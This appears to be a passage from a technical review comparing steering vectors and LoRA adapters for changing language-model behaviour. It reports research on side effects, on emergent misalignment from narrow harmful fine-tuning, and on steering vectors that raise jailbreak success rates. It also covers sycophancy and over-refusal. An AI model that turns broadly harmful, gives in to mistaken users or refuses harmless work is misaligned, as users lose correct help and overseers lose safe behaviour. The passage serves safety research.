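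Every steering method that produced more of the concept than the baseline also had larger side effects. The baseline was a prompt, written by another language model, that told Gemma to include the concept, so this result doesn't show that steering is worse than LoRA. PSR at every layer raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. An operator who needs a stronger effect than a prompt provides may find those side effects acceptable.

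The average of the eleven measures depends on how they are weighted, so the researchers recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. For more than 99.8% of these sets on both models, no setting of any other method beat the prompt on both the concept and side effects. When most of the weight was on a few measures, this share dropped to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. Someone who cares mainly about one or two abilities could reach a different conclusion.

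Extracted vectors generally had a worse trade-off than trained ones. On the larger model, a difference-of-means vector raised the concept score by 0.46 and lowered relevance by 0.38. PSR raised the concept score three times as much and lowered relevance about half as much.

Some of the lost relevance comes from the task itself. A reply about tax that has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge will be less relevant whichever method the operator uses. Reducing sycophancy doesn't require a change of subject, so the loss might be smaller. The side effect that matters most for a sycophancy vector is that the model may stop accepting corrections, and none of the eleven measures tests for this.

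Side effects also grew when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English. With LoRA on the larger model, the concept score rose by an average of 0.99 in those languages and 0.82 in English, but relevance fell by 0.51 in those languages and only 0.19 in English. On the smaller model, relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect. Someone who tests an adapter only in English may therefore correctly expect it to work in other languages but miss most of the loss of relevance there.

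### Forgetting and mixed training data

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman and colleagues (2024), is the usual reference for the claim that LoRA preserves a model's earlier abilities better than full fine-tuning. LoRA also learned less of the new material. A method that changes a model less will usually damage it less, so this again raises the question of whether the methods were compared at equal strength.

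Later results show that low rank doesn't guarantee a behaviour adapter will preserve a model's abilities. The always-on safety adapter in *CLEAR* harmed mathematical ability nearly as much as full fine-tuning did, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 adapters did little damage.

Even a rank-1 adapter trained on conversations about sycophancy can change how the model processes arithmetic problems. The adapter adds b(a·x) to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input and a and b are learned vectors, so it shifts the output along b unless a·x is close to zero. The training loss doesn't penalise this shift on arithmetic problems because the training conversations contain no arithmetic.

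Mixing ordinary examples into the training data adds a penalty for side effects. If the mixture includes arithmetic problems with the original model's own answers, any push that makes those answers less likely raises the loss, so training adjusts a and b to avoid it. Training takes longer, since an equal share of ordinary examples doubles the number of tokens. Mixed data helps a fixed steering vector less. Training can find a vector that does less harm on average, but the program still adds it to every arithmetic problem.

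### Adapters and vectors on the same tasks

Hsu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between the two methods. They steered models towards one task, tested them on all 11 tasks, and compared their performance with the original model's on the same prompts. Each test prompt asked for the behaviour being tested, so a drop means the model became worse at doing what it was told.

The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when the target behaviour was refusing toxic requests. The paper's averages include the target task, whose gain offsets some of the losses on other tasks, so the last column leaves that task out.

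| Model | Method | Target task | Average of the ten other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed steering | +26 | −4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CLAS | +25 | −15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | +32 | −20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed steering | +46 | −18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CLAS | +42 | −12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | +56 | −29.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fixed steering | +24 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CLAS | +17 | −5.6 |
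| Llama-3.2-1B | LoRA | +33 | −11.5 |

On all three models, LoRA had the strongest effect on the target behaviour and the largest side effects. The comparison doesn't include adapters scaled down to match the steering vectors' effect on the target, so it doesn't show whether LoRA causes larger side effects for the same change in behaviour.

The losses varied widely around these averages. On Qwen, LoRA lost 78 points on summaries, 62 on making reviews positive and 60 on ornate vocabulary. Its score on MMLU questions didn't change, and its programming score rose by 7 points, so testing only knowledge and code would have missed the side effects. The adapter had probably learned to refuse too readily, since its ten training examples taught only refusal. Hsu and colleagues point out that some of these refusals may be appropriate, for instance when the text to summarise is sexually explicit.

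LoRA did much better when the target was step-by-step arithmetic. Its average change over all 11 tasks was −4.7 points on Qwen, −2.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and +0.6 on Llama-3.2-1B. Fixed steering did worse than LoRA on both Llama models, with changes of −13.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and −2.7 on Llama-3.2-1B. So the target behaviour can matter more than the choice between an adapter and a vector.

An adapter can also fail at its target task and still make the model much worse at other tasks. On the task whose training replies contained only the opening of an answer, LoRA made no progress, yet average accuracy over all 11 tasks fell by 45 to 67 points on the three models. The adapter may have learned to write an opening and stop. Ranks 4 and 8 did little better, so the training data was probably at fault.

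For CLAS, the choice of direction also affected the damage. When the target was step-by-step arithmetic, steering along a random direction lowered average accuracy by 11 to 13 points, while the effect of steering along the extracted direction ranged from a 6.6-point drop to a 1.3-point gain. When the target was refusal, neither kind of direction was consistently better.

Gating should reduce side effects by leaving unrelated inputs alone. The gated adapter in *CLEAR* kept most of the mathematical ability that the always-on adapter lost. Hsu and colleagues tried a gate for steering vectors called DSAS, which multiplies a fixed coefficient by the output of a classifier at each layer. It had little effect on steering strength, raising the average from 65.1% to 67.7% on Qwen and lowering it from 51.3% to 49.0% on Llama-3.2-1B. They didn't measure how DSAS affects other tasks, so this comparison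 doesn't show whether it reduces side effects.

### How one steered behaviour changes others

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, by Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), is the broadest study of unintended changes in behaviour. It covers 67 behaviours, such as taking the initiative, being concise and disclosing uncertainty, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers extracted a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept those that reliably changed their target behaviour, which left 47 to 52 vectors per model. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a judge scored every reply for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of a behaviour's score against steering strength measures the vector's effect on that behaviour.

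Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant effect, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of coefficients. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disruption can't explain the result.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. At one end, the model explained more and took more initiative, and at the other it was brief. This matters for sycophancy because blunt replies are often shorter than flattering ones. A vector computed from the difference between the two could easily make the model terse as well as candid, so a researcher should measure reply length and depth of explanation along with agreement.

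The cosine similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. One reason is that the side effect often depends on which of the two behaviours is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity is the same in both cases, so it can't predict both results. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

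Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that allows for this asymmetry. For a vector v, they estimate the side effect on a behaviour as

(Wv)·r

where W is a matrix that predicts how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later, and r is the direction that a probe uses to recognise the behaviour there. Both come from ordinary, unsteered replies. For the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the commoner sign. It was less good at finding the largest effects, since that depends mostly on which behaviours are easily disturbed by any vector. The forecast can help a researcher decide what to test, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

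The scores are also uncertain. A second language model agreed closely with the judge, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of the 15 behaviours checked. The study covers only extracted vectors, so it doesn't show whether adapters link behaviours in the same way.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming requests answered with insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied it using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and produced it even in small models with rank-1 adapters.

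Researchers usually measure the effect as the share of replies that are both harmful and coherent. If 30 of 100 replies are harmful but 10 of those make no sense, the rate is 20%. Without the coherence condition, a model that produced disturbing nonsense would count as misaligned.

Steering vectors can cause the same problem. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) took vectors from LoRA fine-tunes on narrow harmful data and added them to the original model. Without a vector, Qwen3.5-27B almost never gave harmful replies in two safety tests. With a vector from the insecure-code fine-tune, it gave harmful replies in all 16 of the tests' categories. Vectors from fine-tunes on medical, financial and sports advice also raised the rate of harmful replies. The effect appeared in several other open models, although its severity varied widely.

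In many categories, the steered model gave more harmful replies than the fine-tuned model from which the vector came, and inserted less irrelevant code into them. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering may be more dangerous than fine-tuning. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they didn't match the two interventions for strength. As the steering coefficient rose, the rate of misaligned replies increased and then fell as the text became incoherent, so the comparison depends on the coefficient they chose.

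Turning an adapter into a vector doesn't filter out what the adapter learned from its training data. An operator who downloads a vector should therefore test it as thoroughly as a downloaded adapter, including on subjects unrelated to its stated purpose.

Mixing good data with the bad is only a partial remedy, since *Conditional misalignment* found that certain cues in a prompt can still trigger the misconduct. Removing the harmful examples before training is safer than diluting them. In a sycophancy dataset, these include examples in which the model defends a wrong answer, especially on medical or legal questions. They teach the model to give bad advice confidently, even though nobody intends them as harmful data.

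### Safety losses from ordinary vectors, and a correction

A vector can weaken safety even if nobody built it from harmful data. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, extracted vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) and sent harmful requests to three steered models in seven ways, including six kinds of attack designed to get past refusals. These are the average percentages of requests that succeeded:

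| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Corrected vector | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Earlier work had identified a direction in the activations that controls refusal, so a vector that overlaps with it might interfere with refusals. The third row shows that removing this overlap helped only a little. This is consistent with Ong and colleagues' finding that a vector's low similarity to a refusal direction was no evidence that it would leave refusals unchanged.

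Li and Kasneci instead learn which part of the vector does the damage. If r is a direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

v − (r·v)r

For example, if v is (3, 4) and r is (0, 1), the corrected vector is (3, 0). Training adjusts r to restore refusals of harmful requests, but the steered replies must stay close to those from the original vector, and the model must not refuse more harmless requests.

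The corrected vectors kept 88% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. They also worked against three kinds of attack that the training hadn't included. Refusals of harmless requests rose by about 4 points at most. When the researchers dropped both limits for one vector on Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the intended effect reversed.

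The correction requires gradient training, which extracted vectors otherwise avoid, as well as sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Operators should also test the vector with the coefficient sign they plan to use. On the Qwen models, the original vectors weakened safety mainly when added, but on Llama, subtracting them could weaken it too. A sycophancy vector with a negative coefficient may therefore still weaken safety.

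An operator could apply the same formula to the columns of any adapter B matrix that writes to the residual stream. It is unknown whether this would work, because Li and Kasneci corrected only steering vectors, and an adapter can also affect refusals through its changes to the query and key matrices.

### What switching off restores

Switching off a separate adapter or a steering vector restores the original model, including any ability the adapter or vector had suppressed. An operator can leave an adapter off for mathematics problems and turn it on for conversations where sycophancy is a concern.

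Turning off a steering vector doesn't undo what the model has already written. If the vector made the model give in to a mistaken user, that reply stays in the conversation, and the original model may continue in the same way. The server's cache may also hold keys and values computed while the vector was on. A clean comparison therefore needs a new conversation, or at least a new reply generated from the point where the vector was turned on.

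Once an adapter is merged, it can't be switched off for one request and left on for another. Undoing the merge requires the adapter file and the exact scaling used, and even then rounding leaves small errors. Suppose a weight of 1.0 is stored in bfloat16 format and merging adds 0.003. The nearest value the format can store is still 1.0, so the weight doesn't change. Subtracting 0.003 later gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.996, lower than the original weight. Keeping a copy of the original weights avoids the problem.

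Training a model further after merging an adapter into its weights makes the merge harder to undo. Subtracting the adapter removes the original change but leaves everything the model learned while the change was in place. The same is true of a steering vector stored as a bias. One safety advantage of merging is that a server can't accidentally run the model without the adapter. For a safety adapter, that may matter more than being able to switch it off, but a sycophancy adapter with uncertain side effects is better kept separate until it has been in use for some time.
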